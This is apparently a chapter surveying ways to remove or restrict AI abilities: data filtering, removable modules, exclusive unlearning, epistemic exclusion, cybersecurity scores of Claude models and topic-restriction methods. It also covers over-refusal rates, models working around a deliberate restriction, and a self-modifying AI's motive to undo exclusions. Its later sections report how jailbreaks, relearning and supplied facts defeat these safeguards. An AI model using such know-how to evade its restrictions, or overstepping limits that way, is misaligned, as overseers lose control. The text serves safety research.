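In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of document filtering on a subject closer to the real worry. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered the training documents to try to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with questions written by specialists on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions were meant to be relevant to weapons but harmless in themselves.

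The stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. These documents made up about 8 per cent of the main training data. A weaker version sent some of the suspicious documents to a classifier, which could restore them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when all the answers were shown together, perhaps because such tests contain clues. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of the test, and O'Brien and colleagues had to remove many questions that models could answer from the choices alone. The researchers found no loss of performance in subjects unrelated to biology.

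They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid that method but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

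Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. In their largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after token removal. The two studies don't establish how durable document filtering is in general, because they used different measures and subjects. Rathi and Radford measured how well models predicted text about medicine, a subject so common that a document filter is likely to miss much of it, while the other study measured answers about a rare subject.

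O'Brien and colleagues point out that even 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, since someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They think the shortage of good training material may be a bigger obstacle, because the harmless research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave much less protection when the models could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and gave the models that summary along with the question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read the summary and find the facts they lacked. Adding the scrambling method prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the text.

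For the parcel planner, a web browser could therefore cancel much of the benefit of filtering. A planner that had never learned how the council works could read about it on the council's website, and would have reason to whenever that might help parcels arrive on time. Removing knowledge makes a system more dependent on exploration, so filtering works best when designers also control what the system can read. Drexler's "knowledge metering" combined the same two measures. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a company gives only trusted users' models access to a library of sensitive material.

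Filtering is also less suited to removing a tendency than a body of facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on behaviours that require more precise information. A model can't describe a laboratory method without having learned the details, but it can be rude without having been trained on any particular rude document. If they are right, removing texts about money or influence might make a planner worse at getting them but would not reliably stop it from seeking them.

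### How complete an absence can be

Developers of biological models already filter their training data, which further narrows models that are already specialized. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The training data for Evo 2, which models DNA, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

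Even if a perfect filter left nothing from the excluded data in the model, the model might still learn the subject quickly later, because permitted material may teach skills that help. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) supports this with a proof and an experiment. Rescaling some of a model's internal numbers made it slower to retrain than another model, although the change excluded no further data and left the model's answers the same. Slow relearning is therefore not a direct measure of how much knowledge a model lacks, though it is useful in practice.

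Filters can only estimate which documents will teach a subject. One response is to combine filtering with active suppression during training. In *DETER* (2026), this made medicine substantially harder to relearn than filtering alone or unlearning after training did, with limited damage to other abilities.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Developers can also let a model learn the unwanted domain but control where it stores the knowledge. Pruning unwanted skills from a finished network is hard because different tasks share the same neurons, as the previous section described. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this sharing by reserving a small part of the network for one subject before training began.

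The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the domain to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of 4,096 other units. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles as usual. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

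This method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from all of it. With this method, once the reserved parts had begun to specialise in biology, even unlabelled biology text mostly changed those parts, and the final deletion removed what they had learned. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget domain and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than one million tokens. Less knowledge leaked into the remaining parts of larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

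Shilov and colleagues' method reduced general performance by as much as losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute would. For neighbouring subjects, the fair comparison is with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science to catch stray biology. The method removed more biology than that filter and kept more of the other three subjects. It kept less of them than a weak filter that removed only the articles labelled as biology.

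When the researchers trained the models on biology again, a model that had undergone unlearning caught up with an ordinary one after 13 million biology tokens. The strictly filtered model and the model with its removable parts deleted each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. Confining a subject to removable parts was therefore about as durable as filtering. Its advantages over filtering include giving the developer both a complete model and a restricted one from the same training run.

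In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which they could switch on or off in any combination. One training run could then replace five models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the compute. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the effect on the removed subjects grew with model size.

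A model can keep much of its ability in a domain after its knowledge of that domain is removed. In an experiment with children's stories, a model with its module for deadline stories switched off predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model would after 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never read a deadline story matched an ordinary model at 65 per cent. Most of what a model needs to predict a deadline story is ordinary English, which the other stories also teach. Other text would likewise teach much of what a planner needs to write a persuasive letter.

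A software supplier could use modules to sell one model to many customers. It would switch off the cybersecurity module for the delivery company and leave it on for a security firm. But a supplier can only switch off subjects that someone separated before training, and the planner would still have all the knowledge in the shared core.

### Keeping one subject and forgetting the rest

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, specifying only what a model should keep and training it to forget everything else. Their aim was safety, since nobody can list every harmful request in advance, but a hospital, for example, can say fairly clearly that it wants medical answers.

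The training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = λ × L_forget + (1 − λ) × L_retain.

L_forget is the average of log p(x) over texts x that the model produces, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. L_retain is the average of −log p(x) over examples from the subject to keep. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. Sasaki and colleagues mostly used 0.6.

Reducing L_forget makes the model's usual output less and less probable, until the model gives nearly equal probability to every possible next token and produces gibberish. Reducing L_retain makes good answers to medical examples more probable. The researchers generated the text to be forgotten by having the model invent a user's message and then reply to it, 40,000 times. This sampled what the model knew without anyone having to list the subjects, and it worked better than using text from Wikipedia or another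 large collection.

A model that answers tax questions with gibberish would be unpleasant to use, so Sasaki and colleagues added a separate rule. If the model's predictions were close to random, the system replaced its output with a fixed sentence politely saying that it couldn't answer. The gibberish would have been harmless even without this rule.

They tested four small models, two from the Llama family and two from OLMo. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way on the same medical examples, without the forgetting part. The table shows average scores on four sets of medical questions and how often each model gave a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.

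| Model | Medical score after ordinary fine-tuning | Medical score after Exclusive Unlearning | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers after Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 38.2% | 36.1% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3B | 45.0% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 35.7% | 35.4% | 14.2% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
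| OLMo 7B | 48.0% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 45.9% | 0.3% |

Exclusive Unlearning preserved nearly all the models' medical ability. No model fell more than about three percentage points below its original score. Another AI graded written answers to medical questions out of five, and the average was within 0.06 points of the average after ordinary fine-tuning. But the models were weak at medicine to begin with, and the smallest were not far above chance on the multiple-choice tests. The results don't show whether the method would preserve the skill of a model good enough for a hospital.

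Sasaki and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time keeping mathematics. On school-level word problems, the smallest Llama model's score rose from 13.1 to 42.7 per cent, and the largest OLMo model's stayed at about 71 per cent. Harmful answers again fell almost to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics produced similar gains, so the improvement came from training on the examples, not from removing other knowledge.

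Sasaki and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on medical examples made three of the four models more likely to answer jailbreaks, and all four more likely to answer harmful questions asked directly. On one set of direct questions, the original models gave harmful answers between 0.9 and 8.8 per cent of the time, and the medical versions between 13.4 and 19.4 per cent. They measured whether a model would help a user who asked for something harmful, whereas in emergent misalignment a model volunteers something malicious. Learning to answer every medical question may weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Anyone who makes a specialist this way, such as a company fine-tuning a planner on delivery records, should retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

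Unlearning only harmful material worked less well against jailbreaks than Exclusive Unlearning. Sasaki and colleagues trained the same models to forget 40,000 harmful examples while keeping their medical knowledge. The models then gave no harmful answers to direct questions, but between 21 and 42 per cent of jailbreaks still succeeded. A map of the models' internal activity suggests that these jailbreaks worked because disguising a harmful question as a story or a game made it look more like an ordinary request, which the models could still answer. Exclusive Unlearning had also removed the ability to answer most ordinary requests, so the disguise didn't help.

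### What the specialist loses

Restricting a model to one subject in this way also removes nearly all its harmless knowledge and skills outside that subject. After the largest OLMo model was trained to keep only medicine, its score on the school-level word problems fell from 71.3 to 0.4 per cent. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge, with four possible answers per question, fell from 44.2 to 23.1 per cent, which is about what guessing would give.

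The boundary was also uneven. On easy science questions, the same model still scored 47.9 per cent, well above chance. The medical models still answered some questions close to medicine, such as what to cook for a sick girlfriend or how to comfort a friend whose dog had died, but they answered some unrelated ones too. For example, they could write an e-mail apologising to a customer for a delayed order, presumably because their training examples had taught them to write considerate replies.

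A company that wanted to keep only knowledge of parcel delivery would face both problems. If its examples contained routes and addresses but no letters about strikes, the planner might respond to the first strike notice with a refusal. If they included enough letters to cover strikes, floods and council votes, they would preserve much of the general skill the company had hoped to remove. Exclusive Unlearning therefore looks more useful for calculating routes, where the company may not need a language model at all, than for reading e-mails.

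Sasaki and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by giving a Llama model random parameters and training it only on the 40,000 medical examples. It never learned to write, and its answers were either the word "the" over and over or strings of commas. A second model, trained on the mathematical examples, produced stray numbers. This confirms that the specialist depended on language skills from its earlier, broader training, much as Michaud and colleagues' networks depended on learning simpler tasks first. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a specialist could learn from a large medical library, because 40,000 examples are far too few to teach any model a language.

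### Why knowledge often survives unlearning

When Sasaki and colleagues trained one of their finished medical models on 400 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful answers rose to about 40 per cent. The model could not have learned so much harmful material from those examples, so the material must still have been in the network. The researchers conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

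Unlearning changes a model until its answers look right. This is usually easier to achieve with a small change that stops the stored knowledge from reaching the output than by dismantling that knowledge. The small change makes the loss low, which leaves little pressure to alter the model further. Dismantling the knowledge would also damage other abilities that use the same parts of the network, and the retain part of the loss penalises that damage. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who call the small change a "wrapper". A little more training can remove the wrapper, even if that training is unrelated to the hidden subject.

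Some unlearning methods seem to remove knowledge more thoroughly than others. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) removed knowledge of the Harry Potter novels or US senators from models. They measured how closely the people and things in each question were connected to others in the same subject. Before unlearning, models were better at recalling well-connected facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connectedness and recall.

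One unlearning method taught the models to continue Harry Potter prompts with generic text. The correlation shrank to between 0.16 and 0.33 but stayed positive, which suggests that the old connections still worked. Another method trained directly against the facts while keeping the model's other answers stable. The correlation then turned negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the best-connected facts became the least likely to survive. Simply weakening every answer would have moved the correlation towards zero but not below it. The researchers attribute the reversal to well-connected facts sharing parts of the network, so training against each fact also damaged its neighbours.

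They checked this by rewriting questions to mention more, or better-connected, people and things without changing what the questions asked. On poorly connected questions, the rewriting raised recall from 11 to 69 per cent after the first method, but recall fell from 13 to 4 per cent after the second. A model can therefore appear to have lost a fact until the question is reworded in this way, and tests that use only plain questions will miss this. The evidence that the second method does deeper damage is indirect, since it comes from the models' answers and not from inspecting the network.

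Suppression may be enough if the company keeps the model on its own servers, lets people send it only text, and never trains it again. Nobody can then undo the suppression, and Exclusive Unlearning stopped nearly every jailbreak in its tests. Suppression isn't enough for a model that anyone can download. It also works poorly for a planner that the company updates every month with new delivery records, because even harmless updates could bring back some of the suppressed knowledge. The company would have to repeat the unlearning and the tests after each update.

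The durability results below come from different subjects, models and tests, so they give only a rough guide to which method lasts longest.

| Method | What it suppresses | Useful cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' document filtering | Hazardous biology | No observed loss in unrelated subjects | Resisted 300 million tokens of retraining, but not text supplied with the question |
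| Rathi and Radford's token removal | Medicine | Slight loss in biology | Relearning took 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues' removable parts | Biology | 5 to 6 per cent of training compute, and some loss in nearby subjects | Relearning took 7 times as much text as after unlearning |
| Sasaki and colleagues' Exclusive Unlearning | Most things outside medicine or mathematics | Most harmless abilities in other subjects | 400 ordinary examples raised harmful answers to about 40 per cent |

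## Whether an omitted ability returns through general skill

Leaving a subject out of a model's training achieves little if the model can work the subject out from what it still knows. Yudkowsky expected this to happen often. He wrote that a general AI uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a separate handmade module for each, so designers can't simply build a good car module and a poor plane module. Improving the shared machinery makes the AI better at both subjects.

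A system that takes whichever action has the highest expected score has no separate part that produces ambition, because its ambition comes from the scoring and the search. Yudkowsky mentions people who hoped to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", which assumes that such a part exists. He thinks designers need to understand a system's inner processes well enough to know which abilities can be separated from the rest. The parcel planner's knowledge of street maps can probably be separated from knowledge of chemistry, but its skill at agreeing a delivery time by email may not be separable from skill at persuading a customer.

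### Forbidding a single fact

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* defines an epistemic exclusion as a hypothetical limit that stops an AI from modelling one part of reality, or lets it use only a restricted kind of model for that part. For example, someone might want an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in their basement. This would be hard to build because most facts are linked to many others, so the AI might create something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same function in its predictions.

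The parcel company might forbid its planner to learn which households are on holiday, because burglars could use such a list. But the planner still has to predict failed deliveries, so it would soon hold a list of addresses where deliveries will probably fail until the 14th, which would give burglars the same information.

Arbital's other example is a very good mathematician that must never know whether 333 is a prime number. One route to the answer is casting out nines, an old rule for checking sums by adding up digits. Since 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1,

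333 = 3 × (99 + 1) + 3 × (9 + 1) + 3 = (3 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3).

Suppose designers want to keep an AI mathematician from discovering that 333 isn't prime. The number can be written as (3 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3), and 9 divides both brackets, so 9 divides 333. The designers could make the mathematician ignore this rule whenever it sees 333, but it would still find a factor if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). If they block that sum too, it can still notice that 3 divides both 300 and 33. Each block removes some of its ordinary arithmetic and always leaves another way to reach the same result.

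The exclusion also lasts only if the AI doesn't want the excluded knowledge. If knowing about the basement would improve its other predictions, an AI that can modify itself has a reason to remove the exclusion. Arbital reports that nobody has investigated how to build an AI that doesn't want such knowledge. The entry does allow that most practical exclusions could be imperfect and still work. The planner's records may be useless to a burglar if it has only a vague idea of who is on holiday.

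### Keeping an AI from modelling minds

Modeling human minds is the most serious candidate for exclusion. An AI that understands its programmers in depth could manipulate them. Arbital also lists "mindcrime", the worry that an AI might model a person in so much detail that the model itself was conscious, and that the AI could then hurt or delete it. A "behaviorist genie" would avoid both dangers by modeling other minds only in the detail its designers have approved, a limit Yudkowsky describes as a whitelist.

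How much this limit would reduce performance depends on the job. A program that calculates van routes could store the chance that somebody answers the door at each address in each hour. It can do this without modeling why people go out, so the limit would have almost no effect on it. Stockfish already plays superb chess without modeling its opponent's thoughts.

A system that takes instructions in ordinary language would lose much more without a model of minds. When a dispatcher writes "keep the bakery happy this week", the planner has to guess what the dispatcher means and what would annoy a baker. A manipulator uses much of the same knowledge. An AI without it would also be bad at noticing that a plan would horrify the people who asked for it, so it would have to ask them far more questions, and it might not know which ones to ask.

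A language model seems unable to satisfy the limit, since it has to represent the people whose writing it predicts. Even if a developer filtered out every passage about thoughts and feelings, the remaining text would still have authors with intentions, and the model would have the same reason to represent them that the AI in the other example had for representing the basement.

### Claude Opus 5

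Anthropic has since tried a less extreme omission than all knowledge of minds. It intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still improved substantially on these tasks because it had become more capable in general. It came close to the company's Mythos 5 model at finding vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could use, but remained well behind at writing exploits, the working attacks that use those faults.

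The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released a month earlier. Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8.

| Test | What it counts | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (open-source programs, no clues given) | Targets where the model found a fault | 54.5% | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| | Complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
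| Firefox (an old version, known crashes given) | Attempts with at least partial success | 13.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| | Attempts with a complete exploit | 0% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench (repaired faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | Complete exploits | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench (simulated operations with many stages) | Operations completed | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

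Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards turned off. The Sonnet 5 card wrongly gives 38.5 per cent as the share of OSS-Fuzz targets where Opus 4.8 failed. The Opus 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 both give it as the share where Opus 4.8 succeeded. Sonnet 5 therefore found faults more often than Opus 4.8, although the Sonnet 5 card ranks it slightly lower.

The two Opus models are the most informative pair because Anthropic avoided cybersecurity tasks in training both. The number of complete Firefox exploits in 250 attempts still rose from 22 to 131. The obvious explanation is general improvement, since Opus 5 is also much better at programming and long tasks.

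Opus 5 wrote fewer complete exploits than Mythos 5, but the gap depends on the test. It wrote three-quarters as many on ExploitBench, about three-fifths as many on Firefox and less than a third as many on OSS-Fuzz, where the numbers are small.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. In findings that Anthropic reproduces, the institute judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, were about equally capable of attacking small business networks with weak security once they had access. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network that no model has fully overcome, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. The networks had no active defenders and were built around common weaknesses such as outdated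 software and reused passwords, so success probably depends more on patient planning than on inventing new exploits.

### Earlier and later models

Anthropic had tried a more active approach with Opus 4.7. When it announced the model in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities, meaning to lower them without lowering its other abilities. It did not describe the method or a version of the model trained without it, so outsiders cannot tell how well the attempt worked.

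Opus 4.7 was weaker at these tasks than Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was also more capable in general. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known faults from a description, Anthropic reports 73.1 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, released within weeks of Opus 4.7, scored 78.8 per cent. Its rate of complete Firefox exploits was 8.8 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.7, while the two models scored about the same on OSS-Fuzz. If the attempt to reduce these abilities did lower Opus 4.7's scores, Opus 4.8 soon recovered at least some of the loss on two of the three tests.

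Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks either, and attributes whatever skill it has in them to general improvement. Sonnet 5 beat its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on three of four tests. On the fourth, CyberGym, it scored 52.7 per cent, down from Sonnet 4.6's 65.2, even though it was better at programming in general. So an omitted ability can decline while related skills improve, at least on some measures.

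Later releases closed the gap that Opus 5 had left. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported for it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, two months after Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places the new model level with Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, on most work. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the document.

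The Opus 5.5 result has two possible explanations. If Anthropic again avoided training on cybersecurity tasks, general improvement closed even the gap in writing exploits, and the omission delayed the ability by about two months. If Anthropic did train the model on such tasks, the result is not evidence that the ability returns by itself. The card's summary of the results doesn't attribute them to either cause.

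### What the omission can explain

None of these releases was a controlled experiment. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their cybersecurity training, so the gap in exploits has several possible causes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it partly to the training Anthropic avoided and partly to Mythos being a larger kind of model. Anthropic also found Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in biology research, which suggests that a broader difference between the models explains some of the cybersecurity gap.

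Avoiding cybersecurity tasks is also a much smaller omission than it sounds, because some cybersecurity skills are hard to separate from programming. Opus 5 was not deliberately trained to attack software, but it had a lot of practice writing and repairing it. A programmer who looks for the line that makes a program crash is doing much of what a vulnerability hunter does, and Anthropic treats finding faults in source code as a core part of developing secure software. The model lagged at turning faults into attacks, which takes techniques that most programmers never need.

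The model lacked deliberate practice in cybersecurity, but it had probably read about the subject in textbooks, reports of past faults and discussions among security researchers. Anthropic filtered the training data in several ways but does not list removing cybersecurity text among them. The case therefore shows that a model can become good at something without deliberate practice, but not that it can do so without having read about it.

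Results from other companies are weaker evidence than they might seem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's warning that further gains could follow quickly if these abilities are a by-product of better reasoning, autonomy and programming. The Decoder leaves out the "if" and reports that the institute treats this as an established trend. The "if" is warranted, because a high score can't show whether an ability came as a by-product unless the developer reveals what went into the training.

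A proper experiment would train copies of one model that differ only in what their training omits. The first copy's training would include both texts about cybersecurity and practice tasks, the second's would omit the tasks, and the third's would omit both. Roland and colleagues' removable cybersecurity module could provide part of this comparison with little compute, though even their largest model is probably too small to write many exploits with or without the module.

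### Facts and skill

Token filtering kept medical ability out of Rathi and Radford's models, but cybersecurity ability returned in Anthropic's Opus 5. This may be because some abilities depend on specific facts, while others depend on skills that a model can practise on other tasks.

An omitted ability can return if the system can rebuild it from the material that remains. A delivery planner can't work out the entry code for a block of flats from street maps and traffic reports, however intelligent it is. Drexler gives the example of Chinese vocabulary, which a system also can't rebuild from other material. Keeping forty deliveries in order while the roads change is a skill, which a planner could acquire by scheduling nurses or trains. A system can also work out that 333 isn't prime, because this follows from other things it knows.

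O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models support the first half of this distinction, since harmless further training did not restore their missing biology knowledge. Apart from the cybersecurity scores, the best support for the second half is a small incident that Anthropic reports from another test of Opus 5. The task was to rebuild a machine part as a 3D model from a drawing, but the testers had deliberately given Opus 5 no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 used its programming skill to write an image-processing program, extracted the shapes from the raw pixels and reconstructed the part. It did so repeatedly, while no competing model succeeded in five attempts.

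The two kinds of evidence come from very different models, which weakens the comparison between them. The filtered models had at most about 7 billion parameters and little general skill with which to rebuild an omitted ability. They may have failed to regain medical knowledge because medicine consists largely of facts, or because they were too weak to infer much. Filtering had a greater effect in Rathi and Radford's larger models, which supports the first explanation, but only if that trend continues in far more capable models.

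To separate the explanations, a developer would have to filter both kinds of subject out of the same strong model. If the distinction is sound, then as the model becomes more capable, its score on questions like "what dose of this drug is toxic?" should stay near chance, while its score on tasks like finding a fault in unfamiliar code should rise. A page of facts should correct the drug answers immediately but do little for the fault-finding, which should improve with a few hundred practice problems.

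Most useful abilities will turn out to combine facts with general skill. A doctor needs thousands of facts and the skill to decide which ones apply to a patient. Someone planning a parcel network needs access codes as well as scheduling skill. Filtering can make such an ability unreliable by removing the facts, but the skill stays in the model and works again as soon as the facts are supplied.

### Supplying the missing facts

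O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models recovered the omitted ability when the prompt included the relevant facts. This is the easiest case for restoring an ability, because the models did not have to find those facts themselves.

A model with a search engine must first detect that it needs more information, then find the right page itself. The filtered model's answer to the botulism question did not indicate that it was missing anything. A more capable model would be more likely to look up an unfamiliar word before answering. Nobody has yet shown how much of a filtered subject a strong model can recover by searching, and the result would matter to any company that relies on filtering for a system with a web browser.

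The cybersecurity tests show how much a model can do with general skill when it is given the relevant facts. ExploitBench supplies the faulty program and its repair, which reveals where the fault was, and the Firefox test starts from known crashes. A model that had never read a report of these faults would still get much of what it needed from the instructions. Filtering old vulnerability reports out of training would therefore give only limited protection against an attacker who could paste them into the prompt.

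An ability that rests on thousands of connected facts is harder to restore, because a model that reads one article learns only the facts in it and loses them when the job ends. Restoring the ability becomes easier if the system can keep notes. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is better than earlier models at saving notes in files and using them in later sessions. A planner with a browser and such a memory could look up council procedure one point at a time and, after a year, have a fair handbook on a subject that its developers had filtered out. Wiping the notes would prevent this, but it would also delete notes that are useful for the planner's job, such as which doorbells don't work.

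## Restricting what a general model may do in use

If the company can't remove an ability from its planner, it can still restrict how anyone uses that ability. The restrictions below are all authority limits, but they act at different points, from the text the planner reads to the accounts it can open.

| Limit | What the company does | What the limit relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Topic instruction | Tells the planner, in text placed before every conversation, to discuss only deliveries | The planner follows the instruction |
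| Fine-tuning | Trains the planner on examples of declining questions about tax or cooking | The planner has learned where the boundary lies |
| Request classifier | Has a second program read each message and stop unsuitable ones | The second program judges correctly |
| Permissions | Gives the planner no password for the fuel account | The account checks passwords |

The instruction and the fine-tuning work only if the planner cooperates. A classifier or a missing password can still hold when it doesn't.

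### Telling a model to stay on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep to an assigned role. Each model acted as 21 different assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. Instructions described the assistant's job, listed what it should and shouldn't answer, and supplied a reply for everything else. Each assistant received 50 English questions within its role, which three people had checked, and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that another model had reworded to resemble its usual work.

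| Model | Valid questions wrongly refused | Plain off-topic questions accepted | Disguised off-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

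An instruction alone therefore worked well for two of these models and badly for several others. Mistral accepted relatively few disguised questions, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the valid ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each question. One version told the model to concentrate on its original instructions, and another told it to restate the question in its shortest form before responding. To judge the balance, they used the harmonic mean

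score = 2AR/(A + R),

where A is the percentage of valid questions accepted and R is the average refusal rate for the plain and disguised off-topic questions. A model that refuses everything scores zero. The first reminder raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95, with hardly any loss of valid answers. GPT-5 gained about three points from either version. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, the first reminder cut the share of valid questions accepted from 97 to 57 per cent, and its score fell from 80 to 71. The second reminder raised that score to 84. A company would have to test a reminder on its own model before relying on it.

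Exam questions are also easier to classify than many of the requests a delivery company would receive. *COMPASS*, a later test by Choi, Lee and colleagues, used lists of permitted and prohibited subjects for eight industry scenarios, with 5,920 questions that included borderline cases. According to a summary of *COMPASS*, models handled over 95 per cent of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13 to 40 per cent of those that broke a prohibition. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) covers requests that need a divided answer because one company rule permits part of the request and another rules out the rest. If a driver asked the planner for tomorrow's route and a customer's medical history, it should supply the route and withhold the history.

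### Training a model to decline other subjects

Fine-tuning can make refusals more reliable than an instruction can, but only if the training examples are varied enough. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several methods on small models. In one experiment, they wanted a model with 7 billion parameters to carry out six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and refuse everything else. The training examples of what to refuse came only from mathematics and programming. Every method in the paper's table also used a topic instruction.

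| Method | Valid requests refused | Mathematics and programming refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Training to prefer the right reply to the wrong one | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to refuse requests about mathematics and programming, but the model then refused fewer unfamiliar requests than it had with the instruction alone. A planner trained to decline questions about tax and cooking might still answer questions about chemistry. When Yunis and colleagues used more varied examples of what to refuse, ordinary fine-tuning gave the best results. Designers may not need to collect many examples, since most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

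Circuit breakers push the model's internal activity on off-topic requests away from its original pattern, so that it can't produce its usual answer. They worked better on unfamiliar subjects and hostile prompts, but were hard to tune. A probe leaves the model unchanged and, much like a separate classifier, uses a small network to accept or refuse each request based on the model's internal activity. The probe refused the largest share of unfamiliar requests, but also nearly a fifth of the valid ones.

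### Screening requests with a separate classifier

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a classifier that uses the developer's instructions to determine whether a request is off-topic. The parcel company could put one in front of its planner to block questions the planner might otherwise answer, such as one about inheritance tax.

The best-documented commercial classifiers screen for dangerous subjects rather than irrelevant ones, but they show the drawbacks of screening. Anthropic runs them on Claude Opus 5, the model that became good at cybersecurity without deliberate training in it. Anthropic lets users search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks requests to scan compiled programs for them, carry out trial attacks on systems, or write exploits. Based on its own testing, the company expected these classifiers to intervene about 85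 per cent less often than those on Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model with stricter safeguards.

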